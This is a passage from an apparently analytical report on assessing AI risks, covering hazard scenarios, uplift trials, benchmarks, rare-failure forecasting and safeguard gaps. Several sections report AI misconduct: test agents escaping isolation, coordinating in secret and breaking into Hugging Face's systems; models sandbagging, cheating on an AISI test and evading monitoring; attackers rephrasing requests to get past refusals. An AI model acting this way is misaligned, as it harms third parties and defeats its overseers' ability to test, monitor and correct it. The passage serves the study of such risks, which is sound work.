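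A good story for identifying hazards includes a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. Such a story can be useful even if the estimates are poor, because the people responsible can still take that precaution.

Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out what an analyst loses by not writing such stories. In a simple version,

expected loss overlooked per year = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

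Here λ is the average number of times the event happens per year, ξ is the average damage each time, and π is the chance that the analyst thinks of the event anyway. If an event happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion, and the analyst has a 10% chance of thinking of it, the overlooked loss is 0.9 × 0.005 × $40 billion = $180 million a year.

The formula's accuracy depends on the underwriters' estimates of λ and ξ, which nobody can check until the disaster happens. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated damage, but assume that these average out to zero. They won't if a vivid story makes everyone's estimates too high. Carpenter and colleagues fear that this could lead a regulator to delay or ban a useful system, so they propose keeping the storytellers and the estimators apart to let the estimators be sceptical. That should help, but the estimators still need evidence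 for their scepticism. The Atlanta exercise offers limited reassurance, because it was mainly about how large insurers' losses would be, and the probability of a new AI hazard is often harder to estimate than the losses.

Touzet and colleagues make the general case for using both scenarios and estimates. Analysts who don't develop scenarios tend to estimate whatever they have data on, and nobody can decide which scenario deserves money and attention without estimates.

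In all three procedures, assessors must decide when to stop. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, found no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. If the set covers only part of the risk, the total is a lower bound on the risk. It can still help a developer compare two precautions, but it is a poor basis for calling a system safe.

Two teams can make a rough estimate of how many hazards they have missed by listing hazards independently and comparing the lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing some and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. If one team lists 40 hazards and the other lists 30, with 12 on both lists, the second team has found 30% of the first team's hazards. If it has also found 30% of all the hazards, there are about 100, of which the two teams together have found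 58. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems from inside a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI, which published a technical report on the incident in August, had been measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

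The agents searched for the answers to the tests instead of solving them. They got past the controls that kept them off the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI's report describes several earlier warning signs:

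- *8 May*: During training, an agent with a task that it could not complete offline tried to reach the internet and failed.
- *Mid-May*: Agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service.
- *Around 26 May*: Agents reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- *27 June*: A security alert led staff to a test in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
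- *4–5 July*: The agents' activity brought down the shared service, and staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and fixed several weaknesses, then resumed its security tests on 7 July.

The incident began the next day.

OpenAI had foreseen much of this hazard. It had isolated the tests partly to prevent uncontrolled use of the network. Its researchers had also spent about ten years studying "reward hacking", in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. But OpenAI seems not to have foreseen that many agents would share their discoveries and build on one another's work, and it calls this coordination unexpected. Some of its staff had seen the messages by late May, however, so by July the company was neglecting a hazard it had already observed.

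According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand its importance. The company admits that, in hindsight, some early signs could have prompted a faster response. Those signs are easier to spot for readers who know what happened next than they were for staff judging each one as it came.

An assessor tracing pathways might have found this hazard in advance by considering persistent agents together with a service they all shared. STPA would have been more helpful for the events of 27 June, when the staff on call could have stopped the test but did not, and news of what the agents were doing did not reach the people who could have judged its importance. STPA is designed to find this combination of an omitted action and missing feedback. But analysts who drew their diagram from the system's design would probably have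 shown the shared service as a source of software, with no line connecting the agents to one another.

OpenAI needed a longer list of hazards, but it also needed a rule, set before testing began, for which observations would stop the tests.

### Familiar methods and a new kind of attacker

In November 2026, two writers in Breakthrough Journal argued that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They cite the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents often used methods that human hackers have used for decades. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI had then given the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment. The writers compare such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to extremes so that engineers can learn what to fix. They say they have no special expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their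 careers separating real environmental risks from exaggerated ones.

For a similar reason, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to descriptions of the models as "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Khlaaf attributes the behaviour to a badly specified reward on a task OpenAI had set. OpenAI's own figures also partly support the sceptics. When it repeated the security tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

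The resemblance to older attacks helps people defending computer networks. OpenAI says that basic security measures, such as strong authentication and giving each user as little access as possible, matter as much as ever. But the resemblance is less helpful for predicting how often attacks will succeed. Suppose each attempt at a familiar kind of break-in has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A human team that gives up after 50 attempts has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% chance of getting in. A group of agents that makes 2,000 attempts has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86% chance, and a higher one if the agents learn from each other's failures.

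An analyst who estimated this risk from records of human attacks would therefore get the wrong answer, even with a perfect description of the method. Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard frameworks for cyber risk were built around human attackers and don't account for AI systems that attack on their own. OpenAI similarly warns organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction.

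The comparison with test flights also has a weakness because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. The damage came from a model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so an assessment done only before release would have come too late.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees a more serious precedent. According to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the incident followed almost the same course as an attempt by AI systems to take control from humans would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for a complete takeover. These differences are large, and the incident provides little evidence about how likely future agents are to do both. It is still a good reason to list this pathway as a hazard and look for its early steps.

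The Breakthrough Journal writers mainly advise examining the actual pathways to catastrophe carefully, which Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend. The Breakthrough Journal writers disagree with Christiano mostly about what an assessor would find by doing so.

### How hazards drop off the list

An organisation can also stop tracking a hazard after identifying it. Andrew Maynard describes a case in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, July 2026). In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework committed the company to tracking four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion, meaning the use of models to change what people believe. Each had a scale from low to critical.

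OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The new version covered only severe harms, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Maynard accepts that these measures were real but notes that they had no published thresholds or responses promised in advance. Outsiders could no longer follow how the company's commitments on persuasion changed.

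In May 2026 much the same hazard reappeared as "harmful manipulation" in a different OpenAI document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI described its work on manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks. Regulators now had a say in which risks the company listed, and Maynard sees little evidence that the danger itself had suddenly grown.

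Maynard calls hazards that lose their place in this way "orphan risks". After comparing documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, he identifies four things that help a risk survive in a company's own framework: it is easy to measure, it is severe, outsiders can audit it, and dealing with it does not put the company at a disadvantage to its competitors. (Maynard produced a first version of the paper with Anthropic's Fable 5 and then rewrote it himself.)

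OpenAI's stated reason for dropping persuasion was severity, not difficulty of measurement, but the two are hard to separate in practice. A company can count deaths and dollars, but there is no agreed way to convert a million slightly changed opinions or a loss of trust in elections into either. Such harms will tend to fall below a threshold expressed in deaths and dollars, however serious they are. The old limit on titanium dioxide dust, which was set by weight, had the same weakness.

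An assessor can keep a separate register of unprecedented hazards that have no accepted measure. Each entry needs a named person responsible for it, the reason the hazard has no number, and the evidence that would return it to full assessment. If the company removes an entry, it should publish the reason, because a hazard missing from its framework will probably also be missing from its risk reports.

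## Measuring how capability relates to harm

After identifying a hazard, an assessor still has to estimate how much harm to expect from it. For chemicals, toxicologists use dose-response curves, which pair doses with observed harm. AI developers mostly lack the data for an equivalent curve, because their capability evaluations measure what a model can do but not how much harm follows.

### Why a capability score is not a dose

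The most common capability evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer usually marks automatically. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model can do at least the tasks it solved. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of computer security questions will probably do about as well on further questions of the same kind. But criminals aren't limited to such questions, so the score may not predict how much the model could help them.

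A capability score also depends on which tools and how many attempts the testers allow, so readers need to know both to interpret it. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Another team gave the same model better software tools, and it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no test of this kind can set an upper limit on what a model can do. This limitation matters less for misuse by people, because the developer only has to find the capabilities that attackers could find. The developer also has some advantages over attackers, since it can retrain a copy of the model for dangerous tasks and use versions without safety training. It loses these advantages if someone steals the model, and the advantages may not be enough against a government with its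 own specialists.

Even a perfect measure of ability would leave out the people who use the model. Assessors call the help that people get from a model its uplift: how much better they do a harmful task with the model than with the other means they have. In a simple case,

extra successes = people who try × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

If 1,000 people try something harmful and a model raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, ten more of them succeed. If a search engine would also have raised the rate to 3%, the model adds no successes, even though its benchmark score is the same.

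### Benchmarks, red teams and uplift trials

Developers use two other kinds of test to come closer to measuring harm. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. In a randomised uplift trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the model, then compare how well people do with and without it.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
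|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model can do at least these tasks | Whether anyone could use the answers to cause harm |
| Expert red-teaming | A particular dangerous use is possible | How often other people would manage it, and whether they would need the model |
| Randomised uplift trial | How much the model changed these people's success at this task | The effect on other people, other tasks and later models |

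If a red team finds nothing, that provides some reassurance, but only in proportion to the team's skill and the time it spent. Any success may be partly due to the team's own expertise. An assessor needs a comparison group to estimate the difference in the formula, and only the trial has one.

Trials are also the slowest and most expensive option. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how developers can begin with cheaper tests. They first compare the new model with an earlier one they judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, they can usually stop. Otherwise they test whether the model removes a bottleneck, meaning a lack of skill that has so far kept most people from causing the harm. If they can't find a remaining bottleneck, they simulate a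 large part of the harmful project, with and without the model.

The first comparison mainly suits models that are behind the frontier. If a new model does everything better than its predecessors, its developer has no safe model to compare it with and has to start with the more expensive tests.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By 2025, leading models outscored experts on several biology benchmarks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models also made beginners better at laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual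 safety filters switched off.

The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of genetic material in a sample. Nobody told them how to do the tasks, so they had to find a method and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

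The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three middle tasks. Five people did so with the internet alone and four with AI.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
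| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three middle tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A ratio of 1 means the groups did equally well, and the interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The cell task came closest to significance, with a gap in AI's favour that chance would produce about 6% of the time if AI made no difference.

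Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on the cell task was wider (80% with AI, 63% without) and statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, and the people who stayed may differ from those who left. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner on average.

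Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, even when they did not finish.

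Participants who used the models more did not do better on the cell task, which Hong and colleagues see as evidence against a simple dose-response relation between AI use and success. This evidence is fairly weak because people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

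### What the result rules out

A trial can miss a real effect if too few people succeed in either group, but this one is good evidence against a very large effect. The 95% interval for the main measure runs from 9.9 percentage points below the internet group's success rate to 6.9 points above it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap of almost 22 points. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gap of 15 points. Both gaps are far outside the interval.

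The trial's results are still consistent with AI doubling the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. A developer can't treat the results as proof of safety when the potential harm is a disease outbreak, because doubling the number of successful attempts would matter a great deal.

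Real attackers might benefit less from the same models than the participants did. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, the organisers had simplified some of the tasks, and members of the public normally use models with the safety filters on.

Other differences could make the uplift larger. People are getting more practice with AI, developers have built specialised biology tools on top of general models, and the general models have improved. OpenAI classes its recent GPT-6.2 models as "High" for biological and chemical capability in its safety documentation, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

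The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes about which pieces of DNA to use. A better model could probably correct these mistakes even if its users' manual skills didn't improve. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out six months later, so a developer that releases several models a year could hardly repeat the whole trial for each one, but it could run a shorter trial on the tasks that held people back.

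### Smooth progress and sudden success

Removing one obstacle can matter a great deal when a task has many steps. Suppose a harmful project has 20 steps that succeed or fail independently, and all of them must succeed. If a model completes each step with probability p, it completes the project with probability p²⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
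| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

A developer that tests single steps will see fairly steady progress, while one that tests only the whole project will see almost none for several generations of models and then a rapid rise. The success rate can also jump without any improvement in the model. If a model with a reliability of 0.80 per step detects each failure and can retry the step once, its reliability per step becomes 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and its chance of completing the project rises from 1% to 44%.

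The steps of a real project are seldom independent. In the biology trial, 18.4% of the internet group assembled the DNA and 11.8% produced the virus, which they could attempt only after succeeding with the cells. If the DNA and virus results had been independent, about 2% of the group (0.184 × 0.118) would have completed all three tasks, but 6.6% did. This is probably because the same few able or persistent people succeeded at everything, though the numbers are small. Multiplying average success rates can therefore make a long project look harder than it is for the people most likely to finish it.

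Average reliability can also overstate a model's chance of completing a project. If a model has a reliability of 0.99 on 19 steps and 0.05 on the last, it completes the project only 4% of the time. Its average reliability is about 0.94, which would give a 31% success rate if it applied to every step. A new model that raised the last step to 0.99 would succeed 82% of the time, though the average would rise by less than 0.05. Assessors should therefore report the reliability of the weakest step as well as the average.

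Researchers argued about jumps of this kind in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues described abilities that appeared only in larger models and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed close to zero up to a certain model size and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. A test that gives credit only if every digit of an answer is right works much like the 20-step project. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the sharp jumps in arithmetic became smooth improvements. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility.

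The reply gives developers a reason to track partial success, which may let them predict a jump, but the jump would be just as dangerous. An attacker who completes 19 of 20 necessary steps has usually caused no harm yet, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure harm, even if it measures progress poorly.

### How well researchers can predict new abilities

Researchers have since had some success in predicting average progress. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of the software tasks that leading models could complete in half of their attempts had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But an assessor can't work out from this trend when a model will be able to help with a particular crime. METR has also since estimated that progress at one developer, Anthropic, has sped up. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues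 thought general progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

Forecasts of specific effects have been wrong in both directions. The experts who predicted the result of the biology trial greatly overestimated the uplift. By contrast, researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, found that new models were becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

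Many developers hope to be warned by precursor abilities, which are easier skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may arrive before the next scheduled test, or the same improvement may produce both abilities at once. In the 20-step project, if one model has a reliability of 0.90 per step and its successor has 0.99, the success rate rises from 12% to 82% with no model in between to test. More frequent tests during training would help with the first problem but not the second.

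### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 99. The difference could easily be luck. A tester would need about 760 questions to detect a true difference of this size reliably, according to the two-group formula used earlier for cancer rates. Yet small differences in accuracy matter most near the maximum score when a task has many steps. If the questions represent steps in the 20-step project, the first model would complete it 54% of the time and the second 82%.

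When AI models score near the top of a test, testers have to write harder questions, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. Scores on the new questions are not comparable with scores on the old ones, whereas a toxicologist can dilute a sample that exceeds an instrument's range and still compare the results. The simplest remedy is to keep earlier models available and run them on the new test too. Otherwise, a developer can't check whether a new model is weaker than one it previously judged safe enough.

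Saturation is easy to notice, since the scores of successive models bunch together near the top, but it is much harder to tell when a model has changed its behaviour because of the test.

### Models that recognise their tests

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes the clues that models use to recognise a test, including inconsistent replies from simulated tools, invented data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain response. The next generation of models may easily recognise a test that earlier models did not detect.

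Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six AI models respect warnings during a task, and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They did worse even though they more often recognised that they were being tested. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real cases.

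The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results considerably, in opposite directions.

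Six models is a small sample, and Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately. OpenAI adds that the models with better test results still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it gave the wrong success rates. To estimate harm, an assessor also needs accurate success rates.

In that study, the test made the models look less safe than they were. A model can also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI found examples of this in tests of GPT-6 Astra, although the company said its findings did not mean the model routinely deceived users. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests, according to thezvi.

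Models may also try to get a better result by cheating. AISI once set up a computer security test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for ways to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test system. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. If a model cheats successfully and nobody notices, its score overstates its skill at the intended task. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitoring may miss some.

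Testers often look for sandbagging and cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that some models can solve fairly hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them. If a model's written reasoning never mentions a test, that is now weaker evidence that the model did not recognise one.

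Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real use, but Infobae notes that models may detect even these if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. Testers can also compare test results with real behaviour, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but for a new model this has to wait until people are using it. A third option is to retrain a copy of the model on examples of the dangerous task, so that it is more likely to show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for known kinds of security flaws. Testers would have no examples of a kind of flaw that only the model can find, so retraining would not work there.

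## Estimating exposure and the reliability of safeguards

To get from a model's capabilities to the harm to expect, an assessor also needs the exposure: who or what comes into contact with the hazard, how much and how often. In the simplest case,

expected failures per day = requests per day × failures per request

For an AI model, exposure has at least five parts: the number of requests, the kinds of people who send them, the tools and permissions the model has, how the developer's own staff use it, and any copies that other people run. The last part matters most for open models, whose developers publish the weights, the internal values needed to run the model.

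### What a developer can count

A company that runs a model on its own servers can count requests almost exactly and knows which tools it has connected to its own products, so an ordinary exposure assessment works well for everyday errors. Suppose the company that expects a billion requests a day finds that 2% of them ask for program code, and that one in 10,000 of the answers to those requests contains a serious security flaw. That makes 20 million code requests and 2,000 flawed answers a day. Reviewers can check both rates on a random sample of real conversations, and the estimate improves with every week of use.

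Users are harder to count by type, because people rarely state their intentions. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic identified about 35 separate biological research efforts that might be cause for concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The company could not be certain whether the people behind them meant harm, and those in its case studies were working scientists. The count also excludes any efforts that Anthropic did not detect.

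A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by giving different groups different access. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 passes sensitive biology requests to another of the company's models, Opus 5, and that the company plans a separate route for professional biologists. If Anthropic verifies who they are, it will know much more about that group's exposure than about the general public's.

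Tools and permissions are easy to list but can change the failure rate enormously. In July 2026 AISI ran one computer security challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, or 8%, a model acted against real targets on the internet (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and kinds of test those runs covered. The rate of 1 in 47,000 could be an average over many harmless set-ups and a few dangerous ones, so assessors should report a separate rate for each combination of model, tools and permissions.

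### A million tests without a failure

Suppose the company tests its new model on one million requests and finds no harmful answers. If each request has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of n tests without any is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With a million tests, the bound is 3 in a million. At a billion requests a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures daily, though the test results are also consistent with zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company would need three billion clean tests, equal to three days of its expected traffic.

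The company can lower this bound by concentrating its tests on dangerous subjects. If one request in 100,000 concerns dangerous biology, the company will receive 10,000 such requests a day, but a representative set of a million tests will include only about ten. Ten clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% on that subject, or 2,600 failures a day. If the company instead tests the model on a million realistic requests about dangerous biology and it handles all of them safely, the bound falls to 0.03 failures a day, or about 11 a year.

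All these figures assume that the tests are independent, but testers often write a few requests and then generate many versions of each. If they write 1,000 requests and make 1,000 versions of each, and all versions of a request succeed or fail together, they have effectively run only 1,000 tests. The bound is then 3 in 1,000, which allows three million failures a day.

The tests must also come from the same mix of requests as real use. Last month's conversations may be a good sample of next month's homework questions, but they won't include uses that only the new model makes possible. The checking must be reliable too, because if the program that checks the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles.

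### People who search for failures

The assumptions that attempts are independent and that requests resemble ordinary use both fail for attackers. After a refusal, an attacker can reword the request based on the results of earlier attempts, and the requests look less and less like ordinary use.

Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past the safeguards. A program that tries a million different phrasings will more likely than not find one that works, and the attacker can then reuse it and share it. The average failure rate over ordinary requests may still be one in a million, but the safeguards will fail almost every time someone uses that phrasing.

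Attackers can also switch models. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who asked Claude in May for help with a grant application. The project would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A test of one model's refusals would not have covered the attempt to use other models.

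Any red team, including a developer's own, can miss ways past the developer's safeguards. Thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that AISI seems much better at finding new ones than Anthropic's other methods. For deliberate misuse, the assessor should therefore report how much time, skill and access a good team needed to get past the safeguards, and how quickly the developer noticed. A failure rate per million requests is more useful for accidents.

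### Forecasting the worst request

A test that records only "safe" or "harmful" doesn't show how likely a harmful answer was. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a refusal once might get a harmful answer on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that have not yet happened in testing by estimating each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it will show the harmful behaviour. Two requests may both have been refused in testing, even though one would get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion.

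The aim is to estimate Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. It is roughly the worst that a developer should expect among n requests. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. Here S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, and a is negative.
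3. Set that share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.)
4. Convert the score back into a probability, Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, under which each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor.

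Suppose that in 1,000 tests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, so the factor is three quarters, and the forecast continues in the same way:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 |

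The worst request in the test set would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. The company should expect a million requests to include one that succeeds about once in 20 tries, and an attacker could exploit that request just by repeating it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models by trying to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance they generated 100,000 requests. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the results.

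The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. Most of the experiments also used a shortcut: they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence or a keyword from it. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers collected many full answers to each request. They correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its tries 75% of the time.

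They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers each of n requests once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if the chance of failure on each request is low. If a million requests each have a one in a million chance of failing independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail.

The researchers never forecast to more than 1,000 times the size of their test sets. A company that runs a million tests and then serves a billion requests a day would reach that factor in one day. Over a year it would serve 365 billion requests, or 365,000 times the number of tests. The forecast also depends on just ten test results, and a few unusual ones can change it a lot.

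A more serious limit for misuse is that the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and nobody adapted their requests to the model's answers. The method thus predicts what happens when only the volume of requests grows. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on real requests after release, which would at least keep the sample up to date.

### A filter that did not run

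A test of a safeguard is informative only if the safeguard also runs in real use. Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers, separate AI programs that block conversations about biological weapons. It first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any conversations on the platforms where contractors try out its models and rate the answers.

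Anthropic disclosed this in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody received warnings that might have revealed the problem.

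Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports only that Anthropic found the gap after publishing its previous risk report in February. To learn what had happened during the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the model with harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

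In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now says the risk at that time was low, one step higher. The February assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic also concludes that other undiscovered gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi doubts that short conversations are safe, since an attacker may need only one piece of knowledge, which a single answer could supply. Reading the old conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged also does not show how many harmful ones it missed. Staff could read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, but even 3,000 without a problem would only put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful conversations among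 them.

### Measuring coverage as well as accuracy

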